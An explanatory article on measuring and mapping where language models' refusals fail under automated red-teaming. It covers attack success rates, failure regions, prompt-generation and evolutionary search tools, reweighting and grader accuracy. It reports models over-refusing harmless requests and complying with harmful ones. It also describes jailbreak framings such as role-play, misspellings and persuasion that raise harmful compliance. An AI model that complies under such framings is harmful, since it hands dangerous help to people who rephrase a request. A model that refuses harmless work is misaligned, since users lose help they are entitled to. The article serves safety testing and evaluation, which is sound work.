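# Mapping where language model safety behaviours fail under automated red-teaming

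## What does it mean to map a model's safety failures?

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a user's prompt. Developers train most public models to refuse some requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, and to answer the rest. This training is imperfect, and its gaps often follow a pattern. A model that refuses a plain request may comply when the same request is written as a line in a play, in another language, or with many spelling mistakes. Mapping a model's safety failures means finding the conditions under which this happens and recording them with figures, so that others can test whether they hold.

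Mapping safety failures is mostly statistical work. Testers send hundreds or thousands of prompts to the model under test (the target model) and record some features of each prompt. Another program labels each response as a failure or not, and the testers look for combinations of features where failures are concentrated. The finished map can be as short as a handful of rules, such as "45% of responses to misspelled role-play prompts are failures".

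### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. A model can fail by carrying out a harmful request, which is called harmful compliance, or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". A programmer who types this wants to stop a running program, but a model may refuse because the words resemble a question about killing an animal.

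Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the two failures as separate conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given":

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe response | harmful prompt)

They measured both rates on 21 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B had the opposite profile, with 0.26% and 29.71%. Airavata-7B did badly on both (40.70% and 11.70%), and Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both (0.80% and 0.16%). There may still be a trade-off within a single model, since training it harder to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones that resemble them. But a tester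 can infer almost nothing about how often a model complies with harmful prompts from how often it refuses harmless ones.

In *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers. If the index measured only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would come first. The index gives these refusals more weight in the average because it covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, leaving out matters of judgment such as bias and ideological preference. It draws on four public evaluations and one of the firm's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

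Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a public version of OR-Bench, a benchmark with two sets of prompts. A refusal scores 1 on the toxic prompts and 0 on the harmless but sensitive ones, so whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on the prompt. From here on, "failure" means harmful compliance unless the text says otherwise.

### Automated red-teaming and the attack success rate

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before a malicious attacker does. People first red-teamed language models by hand, writing one test question at a time. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to automate this work. In their procedure, which much automated red-teaming still follows, one model writes test prompts, the target model replies, and a classifier picks out the harmful replies.

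They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. They had Gopher itself continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone", collected half a million distinct questions, and put each one to the chatbot. A smaller model they had trained to recognise offensive dialogue marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

The grader, the program in the last stage, can be a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a language model with written instructions. The choice affects the measured failure rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,040 responses to eight graders and got failure rates from 1.9% to 7.7%.

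The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the number of attempts that the grader counts as failures divided by the total number of attempts. Wan and colleagues found it in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is an estimate, and that what it estimates depends on the mix of requests, the criterion for success, and how testers combine repeated attempts. For example, suppose a model fails on a request 10% of the time. If a tester tries the request ten times, independently, and counts it as broken when any attempt works, the chance of success against the same model rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

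### Why one rate is not a location

Two models can both have an attack success rate of 10% but fail in different ways. One might fail on a tenth of prompts regardless of their content, while the other fails almost always on one kind of prompt and almost never elsewhere. The second model's developers can identify what to fix, but only if they look beyond the average.

Real tests show gaps of this sort. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables, and it got 58 (36%) wrong. The error rate was 65% on questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. The test measured accuracy rather than refusals, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports a mean safety score of 95.7%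 for misinformation and 24.3% for privacy and impersonation, so an average over all the domains would not describe either one.

Some testers publish their results by type of harm. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for instance, lists a 5.7% chance that a single attempt breaks the chemical-weapons safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, and 6.2% for biological weapons. Separate rates are much more informative than one pooled figure, but type of harm is only one feature among many. The 5.7% rate could still be the average of one framing that nearly always works and a dozen that never do.

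A high rate of offensive replies can mislead too. Perez and colleagues also trained their question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for every offensive reply it provoked. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose from 3.7% to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The model had learned to exploit one weak spot repeatedly. The 40% rate is a fair measure of that weakness but provides very little information about the rest of the chatbot's behaviour.

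### Failure regions

To put this more exactly, let z stand for the recorded features of a prompt, for example "role-play: yes, misspelled: no". P(F | z) is then the probability of a failure given those features, and the overall failure probability is a weighted average of these:

P(F) = Σ P(z) × P(F | z)

The sum runs over all combinations of features, and P(z) is the share of prompts with combination z. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a machine-learning model as the long-run share of incorrect responses when inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution. The formula above expresses the same quantity, broken down by combination of features.

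A failure region is a set of prompts R for which P(F | R) is much higher than it is elsewhere. The tester decides how much higher. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures form extended regions and not isolated points. It scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 and draws the boundary at 0.5.

Suppose a tester sends a target model 1,000 harmful requests, once each, all of which it should refuse. The tester records two features of each prompt: whether it asks the model to play a character, and whether it contains misspellings. The grader finds 100 failures.

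| Features of the prompt | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 100 | 45 | 45.0% |
| Role-play only | 200 | 21 | 10.5% |
| Misspelled only | 200 | 10 | 5.0% |
| Neither | 500 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |

The attack success rate is 10%, and only the second row is close to it. Misspelling alone barely raises the failure rate (5.0% against 4.8%), and role-play alone roughly doubles it. If the two effects added up, prompts with both features would fail about 10.7% of the time, but they fail 45% of the time. The weakness lies in the combination, so a tester who examined one feature at a time would get an imprecise picture of it. The rule "misspelled", for instance, has a failure rate of 18% (55 of 300), mainly because of prompts that are also role-play, which account for 45 of the 55 failures.

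The table also shows that the overall rate depends on the mix of prompts. If each of the four rows had 250 prompts and kept its failure rate, the overall rate would be 16.3%. If no prompts combined the two features, it would be 6.1%.

### Measuring a rule

A rule is a readable description of a region. N is the number of prompts tested and K is the number of failures among them, while n and k are the same counts for only the prompts that satisfy the rule. These counts give four measures, shown here for the combined rule and for the simpler rule "role-play", which covers prompts with or without misspellings.

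| Measure | Formula | "Role-play and misspelled" | "Role-play" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Support | n | 100 | 300 |
| Precision | k / n | 45% | 22% |
| Lift | (k / n) / (K / N) | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Rule coverage | k / K | 45% | 66% |

Support is the amount of evidence behind a rule. Precision is the failure rate inside the region, and lift compares that rate with the overall rate. A prompt that is both role-play and misspelled is 4.5 times as likely to produce a failure as the average prompt in the test. Rule coverage is the share of all failures that the rule accounts for. For the combined rule, precision and rule coverage are both 45%, but only because n and K both happen to be 100. The last column shows that the two measures can differ. The simpler rule takes in 21 more failures and 179 more prompts on which the model behaved well. Which rule is better depends on the use. A developer looking for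 the cause would probably start with the narrower, combined rule, while someone choosing conversations for human review might prefer the simpler, wider one.

Repantis and colleagues instead define "lift" as the failure rate inside a group minus the rate outside it. In the invented data, that difference is 45% minus 6.1%, or 38.9 percentage points.

The remaining measure describes the test as a whole and not any one rule:

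space coverage = combinations of features tested / combinations that exist

Two yes-or-no features give four combinations, and the invented test reached all of them, so its space coverage is 100%. In practice, full coverage would be harder to maintain as more features are added. Adding ten categories of harm and five languages gives 200 combinations, and 1,000 prompts spread evenly would put five in each, too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. Munshi and colleagues divided their space into a grid of 625 cells and placed at least one prompt in 63% of them for Llama-3-8B. Space coverage measures only how much of the space the testers examined, not how weak or strong the model is.

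### From lists of prompts to rules

Early automated red-teaming produced lists of prompts that had made a model fail. Perez and colleagues went further and sorted their 18,444 failing questions into 100 clusters of similar wording. One cluster held questions about what the chatbot would do if it faced no consequences, and another held questions about embarrassing moments. The researchers used the clusters to think of possible repairs, such as adding example dialogues in which a speaker rejects the premise of a question. But they clustered only the failures, and nobody can calculate a cluster's precision without knowing how many similar questions drew a harmless reply.

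In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers inserted the names of many groups of people into the same question templates and compared the share of offensive replies across groups. This experiment did have the denominators needed to calculate a failure rate for a given feature, here the group named in the question, and a map needs such rates.

A year later, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, looked for whole classes of inputs that lead a model to make false statements. They first sampled the target model's ordinary output, then had people label 20,000 of its statements as true, false or neither by common knowledge, and then trained a program to write prompts that provoke false ones. The prompts it learned to write were largely about American politics, which loosely describes a region where the model fails. For comparison, classifiers trained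 on the human labels marked an average of 30% of the target's ordinary output as false by common knowledge. The paper's lasting contribution to the method is probably having people decide what counts as a failure before the search for failures begins.

Testers who want rules with figures attached now work through roughly these steps:

1. **Choose the features.** These are properties of the prompt, such as type of harm, language, framing or spelling. Repantis and colleagues require testers to fix the definitions before they look at the errors they will analyse, because anyone who has seen the failures can invent a feature to fit them.
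2. **Generate the prompts.** Every combination of interest needs enough prompts, including combinations where the tester expects the model to behave well. Those supply the comparison.
3. **Collect the responses.** Chouldechova and colleagues count the settings as part of the target, among them the standing instructions that a developer gives the model and the amount of randomness in its output. So are any filters around it. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, and open-weight models without safety classifiers, since somebody who downloads a model can leave those out.
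4. **Grade them.** Each response gets a label, and the label together with the prompt's features makes one row of data.
5. **Search for regions.** With two features a person can read the answer off a table. Twenty yes-or-no features have more than a million combinations, and testers turn to programs such as decision trees, which split the prompts by one feature after another.
6. **Check the rules on new prompts.** The tester recalculates each rule's figures on graded prompts that played no part in the search.

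The last step, testing a rule on data held back from the search, matters even when the rule looks strong. In the table-lookup test, the difference in error rate between long and short chains was 67 percentage points on the questions that Repantis and colleagues used for the search, and 48 points on the ones they had held back. The measured difference shrank by more than a quarter even though the pattern was real, since they had built it into the questions. The 45% in the invented data has not been checked this way. The rule and its precision both come from the same 1,000 prompts, and another hundred prompts with both features could well give a lower figure.

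## How are the test prompts chosen?

The invented test had 100 misspelled role-play prompts only because the tester wrote that many. With ten, the tester might not have noticed the rule.

Testers can spread their prompts evenly over combinations of features, use earlier failures to search for more, or look for prompts that the model refuses about half the time. The choice affects how to read the results. A failure rate of 30% could come from a weak model tested on evenly spread prompts, or from a fairly strong one after two hours of searching for failures.

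### Balanced combinations of features

Public collections of harmful prompts tend to cover topics unevenly. In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) mention a safety dataset with 839 entries about drugs, only one of which names fentanyl. Their tool, also called ASTRAL, writes new prompts according to a plan with three features.

| Feature | Values | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Safety category | 14 | animal abuse, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm, terrorism |
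| Writing style | 6 | slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings, questions |
| Persuasion technique | 5 | statistics, expert endorsement, false facts, appeal to authority, logical appeal |

ASTRAL's coverage criterion depends only on the prompts, so it needs no access to the target model's internals. In its full form, it requires separate prompts for every combination of category, style and technique. There are 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations, and Ugarte and colleagues generated three prompts for each, or 1,260 in all.

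ASTRAL uses GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, to write the prompts. For each combination, GPT-3.5 receives examples of the style and the technique, and it can look up 20 prompts from the same category that had already drawn unsafe answers. In one configuration it also searches recent news for material. A second copy of GPT-3.5 grades the target's responses. Ugarte and colleagues compared ASTRAL with 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, an existing dataset of harmful questions, on seven models. On five of them, at least two of ASTRAL's three configurations produced more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts.

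Each writing style gets 210 prompts, spread over the same categories and persuasion techniques. For mapping, this balance is more useful than the higher count. If role-play prompts cause more failures than slang prompts, the reason cannot be that the role-play prompts were about worse crimes. Ugarte and colleagues found that role-play caused the most failures, followed by technical terms, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

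In January 2025, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini and the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with the same 1,260 ASTRAL prompts. They manually checked every response the grader had marked "unsafe" or "unknown", and confirmed 15 failures for o3-mini (1.19%) and 151 for DeepSeek-R1 (11.98%). Newer models have replaced both, so the figures are now useful mainly as a worked example.

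The two rates are not quite comparable. OpenAI's service rejected 565 of the 1,260 prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini, and the researchers counted those as safe. DeepSeek-R1 ran on their own server, where every prompt reached the model. The 1.19% therefore measures o3-mini together with OpenAI's filter. Among the 695 prompts that got through, the rate was about 2.2%.

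Slang and uncommon dialects accounted for only 12 of DeepSeek-R1's 151 failures (7.95%). Because the design is balanced, these counts give failure rates of 2.9% for slang and dialect (12 of 420 prompts) and 16.5% for the other four styles (139 of 840).

The design is much weaker on narrow combinations. Each combination has three prompts, so its measured failure rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A pair such as "role-play and financial crime" has 15 prompts, which is still few.

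Balancing prompts across the chosen features also does not ensure that they are balanced on properties nobody recorded. In *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues ran 3,780 prompts written in November 2024 and 6,300 written from January 2025 onwards, and confirmed 87 failures in total. In the category of controversial topics and politics, 4 of the 270 older prompts failed (1.5%), compared with 29 of the 450 newer ones (6.4%). The researchers suspect that prompts about Donald Trump's return to the presidency caused the increase. ASTRAL's three features do not include the news events a prompt refers to, so a map based on those features cannot show the effect of such events.

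### Covering pairs instead of everything

With eight features of five values each, testing every combination would take 390,625 prompts, or more than 20 days at five seconds per test. Software engineers use a method called t-wise testing, which needs fewer prompts because it only has to cover every combination of values for any t features at least once, rather than every combination of all eight.

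Take three yes-or-no features, with eight combinations in total. If t is 2, four kinds of prompt are enough:

| Kind of prompt | Role-play | Misspelled | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Engineers call such a table a covering array. For ASTRAL's three features, an array that covers all pairs needs 84 rows instead of 420. That is the minimum, because category and style alone form 14 × 6 = 84 pairs.

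Kuhn, Kacker and Lei write in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that the method relies on most software faults coming from interactions between a relatively small number of parameters. If that holds for refusals too, testing pairs or triples of features will expose most weaknesses. But the array above has no prompt that is role-play, misspelled and not in English all at once, so it would miss a failure that needs all three features.

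A covering array may also be unbalanced. NIST (2016), the US standards agency, points out in a set of slides that a covering array includes each combination at least once, whereas an orthogonal array includes each one equally often. The small table above does both. Conventional software also usually gives the same result each time, but a language model may not. If one prompt of kind D draws a harmful answer, the cause might be the role-play, the misspelling, the two together or chance. A tester who wants failure rates can use the array to decide which combinations to include, but then has to write many prompts for each.

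In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) try to predict results for the larger combinations instead of testing them. If two disturbances act independently, a classifier that is right 90% of the time under one and 80% under the other should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time under both. Where the measured pairs depart from this, they train a second program on the results for single disturbances and pairs to estimate results for three and four at once. Across five image and language classification tasks, their overall estimates were off by less than 7% and required 60–80% fewer runs of the model.

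Refusals may not behave this smoothly. In the invented data, the same multiplication (0.895 × 0.95) predicts failures on 15% of prompts that are both role-play and misspelled, but the actual figure is 45%, which only testing the two features together would have revealed.

### Search that follows earlier failures

Both ASTRAL's plan and a covering array are fixed before the test starts. If the first hundred prompts show that role-play works and slang does not, the remaining prompts are the same as they would have been anyway. A search uses those early results. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, built one on an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly recombines and alters its best candidates. In their safety study it works like this:

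1. **Draw feature vectors.** A feature vector is a list with one value for each feature. STELLAR uses eight features, covering the category of harm, style (politeness, slang, persuasion and so on) and disturbances such as typos, filler words and missing words. The program starts with 20 random vectors.
2. **Write the prompts.** A language model called Dolphin 3 turns each vector into a prompt, with five harmful prompts from BeaverTails as examples.
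3. **Score the responses.** The target model replies, and GPT-4o-mini scores the reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). A plain yes-or-no label would treat a half-hearted refusal like a firm one and give the search nothing to follow.
4. **Select parents.** The program compares vectors in small groups and picks those with the lowest, most unsafe scores.
5. **Cross them over.** Two parents exchange some of their values. From "fraud, polite, typos" and "weapons, blunt, no typos", the program might make "fraud, blunt, typos" and "weapons, polite, no typos".
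6. **Mutate them.** Each value also has a small chance of changing at random, which brings in values that neither parent had.
7. **Keep the best and repeat.** The program tests the new vectors, keeps 20 for the next round and continues for two hours. It throws out prompts that are nearly identical in meaning to others.

After the search, GPT-4o-mini labels the responses again, this time simply as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe ones count as failures. Failures made up 27% of STELLAR's tests on GPT-5-Chat and 80% on Mistral 7B, on average 2.2 times the rate of the best competing method.

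A search like this tends to settle. Once some combination works, its descendants fill the population, and the program keeps rediscovering the same weakness, much as Perez and colleagues' question writer kept returning to the word "invisible". Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, therefore added three things to make STELLAR-D:

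- **An archive.** The program stores a failing prompt only if its meaning is far enough from that of every prompt already stored. (Other tools arrange their archive as a grid with one prompt per cell.)
- **A reward for distance.** A prompt now scores well for drawing an unsafe reply and also for being unlike its nearest neighbour in the archive.
- **Repopulation.** In each round the program replaces the worst candidates with new random vectors. A variant, STELLAR-DS, draws several vectors for each vacancy and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

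The safety study has 5,600 possible combinations of features. Sorokin and colleagues tested six models, some of them old, and gave every method two hours. The table shows the number of distinct failures, averaged over six runs and rounded. "4-wise" is a covering method with t = 4, and "Random" draws combinations at random.

| Target model | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | ASTRAL | 4-wise | Random |
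|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 45 | 49 | 27 | 27 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 412 | 230 | 251 | 199 | 194 | 198 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 99 | 77 | 59 | 50 | 56 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 96 | 114 | 73 | 79 | 77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 155 | 44 | 39 | 35 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen 3-8B | 269 | 199 | 209 | 111 | 121 | 96 |
| **Mean cluster coverage** | 50% | 60% | 58% | 48% | 61% | 65% |

Plain STELLAR finds the most failures on every model, and the diversified versions pay for their variety with roughly a fifth to three quarters of that count. (The paper's text reports no statistically relevant difference between plain and diversified search here, which is hard to square with 216 ± 17 failures against 96 ± 9 on GPT-4o.)

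The last row shows how varied the failures were. Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods, grouped them into clusters of similar prompts and responses, and calculated the share of clusters that each method reached. Random choice reached a larger share than every search method. On GPT-OSS-120B, STELLAR found more than seven times as many failures as random choice but reached 25% of the clusters, while random choice reached 54%.

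To keep the comparison fair, they sampled the same number of failures from each method, so these percentages measure variety per failure. All 155 of STELLAR's failures may well reach more than a quarter of the clusters. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to map the failures. Runs across the whole project averaged about 900 tests, enough to cover at most 16% of the 5,600 combinations, and plain STELLAR uses many of them to return to areas where it has already found failures.

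Search is still better than random sampling at finding a small region of failures. If the model fails badly on one combination in 200, a random sample of 1,000 prompts will include that combination about five times, too few to support a rule. Once a search finds it, the search can test dozens of similar prompts. These give a good estimate of how badly the model fails there, but leave few prompts from ordinary areas for comparison.

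### Prompts near the boundary

A prompt that a model always or never refuses provides little information about where its refusals begin to break down. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) instead uses Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that searches for prompts on which the model behaves correctly about half the time when its output is allowed some randomness. Correct behaviour means refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

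The method rests on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that places test takers and questions on one scale:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the ability of the model under test and β is the difficulty of the prompt. When the two are equal, the chance of a pass is 50%. In the Rasch model, the information that one trial gives about θ is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a pass. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95, so one trial at the boundary gives about as much information as five trials on a prompt that the model nearly always passes.

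Wang and colleagues build each prompt from a bare request and up to three "skills", additions that make it harder to handle correctly, such as a role-play frame. For harmful requests they have 875 bare requests and 397 skills, and the skills alone can form about ten million different triples. Their search picks a request, a number of skills and the skills themselves, favouring choices that have worked before. A language model combines them into a prompt, the target answers it repeatedly, and the program calculates a reward from the observed pass rate p̂:

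reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 0.5|

A prompt scores 1 if the model refuses it half the time, 0.2 if the model refuses it 90% of the time, and 0 if the model never refuses it. The search uses more skills when prompts are too easy and fewer when they are too hard.

Wang and colleagues ran each prompt 40 times on nine reference models to put the prompts on a common scale. They kept the prompts that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, which left 293 for harmful requests and 299 for over-refusal. The order of difficulty barely changed when they left out any one model (rank correlations of at least 0.978 in these two categories).

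The search also worked roughly as intended. For seven of the nine models, the harmful prompts it found had an average predicted pass rate between 47% and 63%. The exceptions were Mistral-Nemo-12B at 71% and a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 at 83%, which a single scale of difficulty probably does not describe well.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models from families outside the reference panel. One of them, Falcon-H1R-7B, was very cautious. It scored +3.60 on refusing harmful requests, while no reference model scored above +1.05, and −2.20 on answering harmless ones, while none scored below −1.27. By the formula, on prompts that a reference model of average ability passes half the time, Falcon would refuse about 97% of harmful requests and answer only about 10% of harmless ones.

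A quick test with only some of the reference prompts put Falcon's refusal score at +4.91, because few of those prompts were hard enough for Falcon. After the search added 47 usable prompts near Falcon's boundary, the estimate fell to +3.12.

Boundary prompts are useful for locating where a model's behaviour changes, since a small change of wording or framing there can change the result. But they cannot be used to estimate a model's failure rate. The search targets a 50% attack success rate on every model, so rates computed from its prompts would look similar for strong and weak models. The search also avoids the regions where a model fails most consistently, which are the ones a developer would most want mapped. If a model always complied with misspelled role-play requests about weapons, for example, those prompts would earn no reward, and the search would move on to prompts that succeed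 less often.

### Why failure rates from a search mislead

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming shifts the distribution of prompts towards those that succeed. It can show where and how a model fails, but not how probable such failures are under a distribution fixed beforehand. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly states that a single input that triggers a failure does not establish how frequent the failure is.

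Suppose that, in the invented data, a search finds the weak combination early and uses 700 of its 1,000 prompts on it and 100 on each of the other three. The model has not changed, so each combination has the same failure rate as before.

| Features of the prompt | Prompts in the search | Expected failures | Share of the original test | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Role-play and misspelled | 700 | 315.0 | 10% | 0.14 |
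| Role-play only | 100 | 10.5 | 20% | 2 |
| Misspelled only | 100 | 5.0 | 20% | 2 |
| Neither | 100 | 4.8 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 335.3 | 100% | |

The raw rate is now 33.5% instead of 10%. To undo the distortion, the tester gives each prompt a weight:

weight = share in the intended mix of prompts / share in the search

The weak combination makes up 10% of the intended mix and 70% of the search, so each failure there counts as one seventh of a failure. A failure among prompts with neither feature counts as five. The weighted failures are 45 + 21 + 10 + 24 = 100, which is again 10% of 1,000.

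Oversampling can be a reasonable choice for a tester who mainly wants to measure the weak combination. With 700 prompts instead of 100 in that combination, the standard error of its failure rate (the typical size of the chance error) falls from about 5 percentage points to 1.9. The standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.95 points to about 1.3, because the overall rate now depends heavily on a few prompts from the larger groups.

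The 11.98% for DeepSeek-R1 is an average over six writing styles in equal numbers, and no real population of users writes in that mix. Balanced tests like this are easy to reweight because the tester sets the share of each style. If four fifths of the harmful requests to a service came in slang or dialect, and the rates within each group stayed the same, the expected average would be about 5.6%.

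Search logs are harder to reweight because the weights require a known probability for each prompt, and in an evolutionary search that probability depends on all of the target model's earlier answers. Counting how often the search visited each combination of features helps only if the prompts within a combination are a fair sample of it. A program that also refines the wording of its prompts will inflate the failure rate within a combination, and weights based on features cannot correct that. Weighting also cannot make up for combinations the search never visited, which were at least 84% of the total in a typical run of STELLAR's safety study.

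The dependable remedy is a fresh random sample. The tester uses the search to find candidate regions, then draws new prompts from the intended mix without looking at earlier results, and calculates failure rates from those new prompts alone. If a region is rare, it makes sense to draw extra prompts at random from inside it and give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. This is simple because the tester knows the probability of drawing each prompt.

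For very rare failures, even that can take too many prompts. Eshra and colleagues use a search that tracks the probability of reaching each level of severity. It starts with random prompts and keeps, say, the tenth with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the responses severe enough for that tenth, until it has a new sample from it, and repeats the process. If 30 of 100 prompts cross the failure threshold after two such rounds, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%.

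They applied this to runaway length and repetition in the models' answers, not to refusals, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from random points in another model's vocabulary, so they present the results as controlled comparisons, not estimates of what users will encounter.

Weighting also works on the responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples harmful responses more often than the target model would produce them, then gives them less weight to correct for this. For most of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. The method estimates the chance of failure on a given prompt, but not how common such prompts are.

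### When the prompt lacks the feature

All these calculations assume that a prompt labelled "misspelled" contains misspellings, but in ASTRAL and STELLAR the label records what the generator was supposed to write. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes misses the intended features. For a related test of a car navigation assistant, they had two experts review 50 generated requests, who judged 93.5% of them valid on average.

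Errors of this kind make the map's failure rates inaccurate. Suppose the true failure rate for misspelled role-play is 45%, but the generator omits the misspellings from a fifth of the prompts. Those prompts contain only role-play, which has a failure rate of 10.5%, so the recorded rate drops to 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 10.5%, or about 38%. If the generator omits misspellings more often in some languages or categories than in others, the map will also show differences between them that don't come from the target model.

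A more serious error is a prompt that is meant to be harmful but isn't. For example, Ugarte and colleagues illustrate ASTRAL's question style with a question about how community programmes could better prevent cruelty to animals. The grader will rightly mark a helpful answer as safe, but the test then counts the prompt as a harmful request that the model handled well, which makes the failure rate too low.

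Testers can catch many of these cases by checking which features the finished prompt has. A spell-checker can count the errors, a language detector can confirm the language, and a person or a second model can judge whether the request is harmful. It is best to record both the requested features and the observed ones, because the sampling probabilities apply to what the tester requested, while a rule about the target model's behaviour should describe the text it received.

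## How far can automated graders be trusted?

The calculations so far have treated the grader's labels as correct. But if some of the 100 failures in the invented data are false alarms, the rules may describe the grader's mistakes as much as the target model's.

### What different graders measure

The simplest graders search a response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and record a failure if they find none. This measures only whether the model refused. The list of 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues took from earlier research includes "never" and "is not", so working instructions for a crime would count as a refusal if they contained either phrase. Phrase matching can also record a failure when the response is harmless. One model agreed to a bomb-making request but then gave a recipe for a sauce, which would count as a failure unless it contained one of the 37 phrases.

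Trained classifiers are models fine-tuned on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a benchmark of harmful requests, measures compliance. It takes the request and the response and checks whether the response is an example of the requested behaviour. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's moderation service also checks for harmful content, but it scores the response without the request.

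Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language. Wan and colleagues dropped a toxic-language classifier from their comparison after it flagged 3 of 1,040 responses, none of which were among the 48 that a person had labelled as failures.

Language models prompted to grade responses are often called LLM judges, and what they measure depends on their instructions. Some are given a one-line prompt for a harm score from 1 to 5. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each one.

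A model may respond to a request for fake news with an obvious joke, which is arguably compliance but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Wan and colleagues settled such cases by severity. For weapons or hacking, they counted any response that agreed and gave steps, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, they counted only content that could plausibly cause harm.

Few researchers spell out what they count as harmful. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harmfulness and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader. For grading, 39 papers used classifiers, 35 used prompted models, 14 used phrase matching and 13 used human labels, with some papers using several methods.

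### Graders against human labels

Wan and colleagues gave their eight graders 1,040 responses from two old Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model received 520 harmful requests, altered by an automated attack. The first author labelled every response using a written guideline, without seeing any grader's verdict, and counted 48 failures (4.6%).

The table combines results from the two models. Sensitivity is the share of the 48 real failures that the grader caught, and the false-positive rate is the share of the other 992 responses that it wrongly flagged. The four judges are all GPT-4o with different prompts.

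| Grader | Misses | False alarms | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 85% | 2.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 94% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 56% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 35 | 45 | 27% | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Judge, score, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 67% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Judge, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 79% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
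| Judge, score, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 85% | 2.4% | 6.3% |
| Judge, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 81% | 0.8% | 4.5% |

The highest measured rate is about twice the lowest. Llama Guard 3's error rates look excellent, but almost a third of the responses it flagged (20 of 65) were false alarms, because acceptable responses outnumbered failures by about twenty to one.

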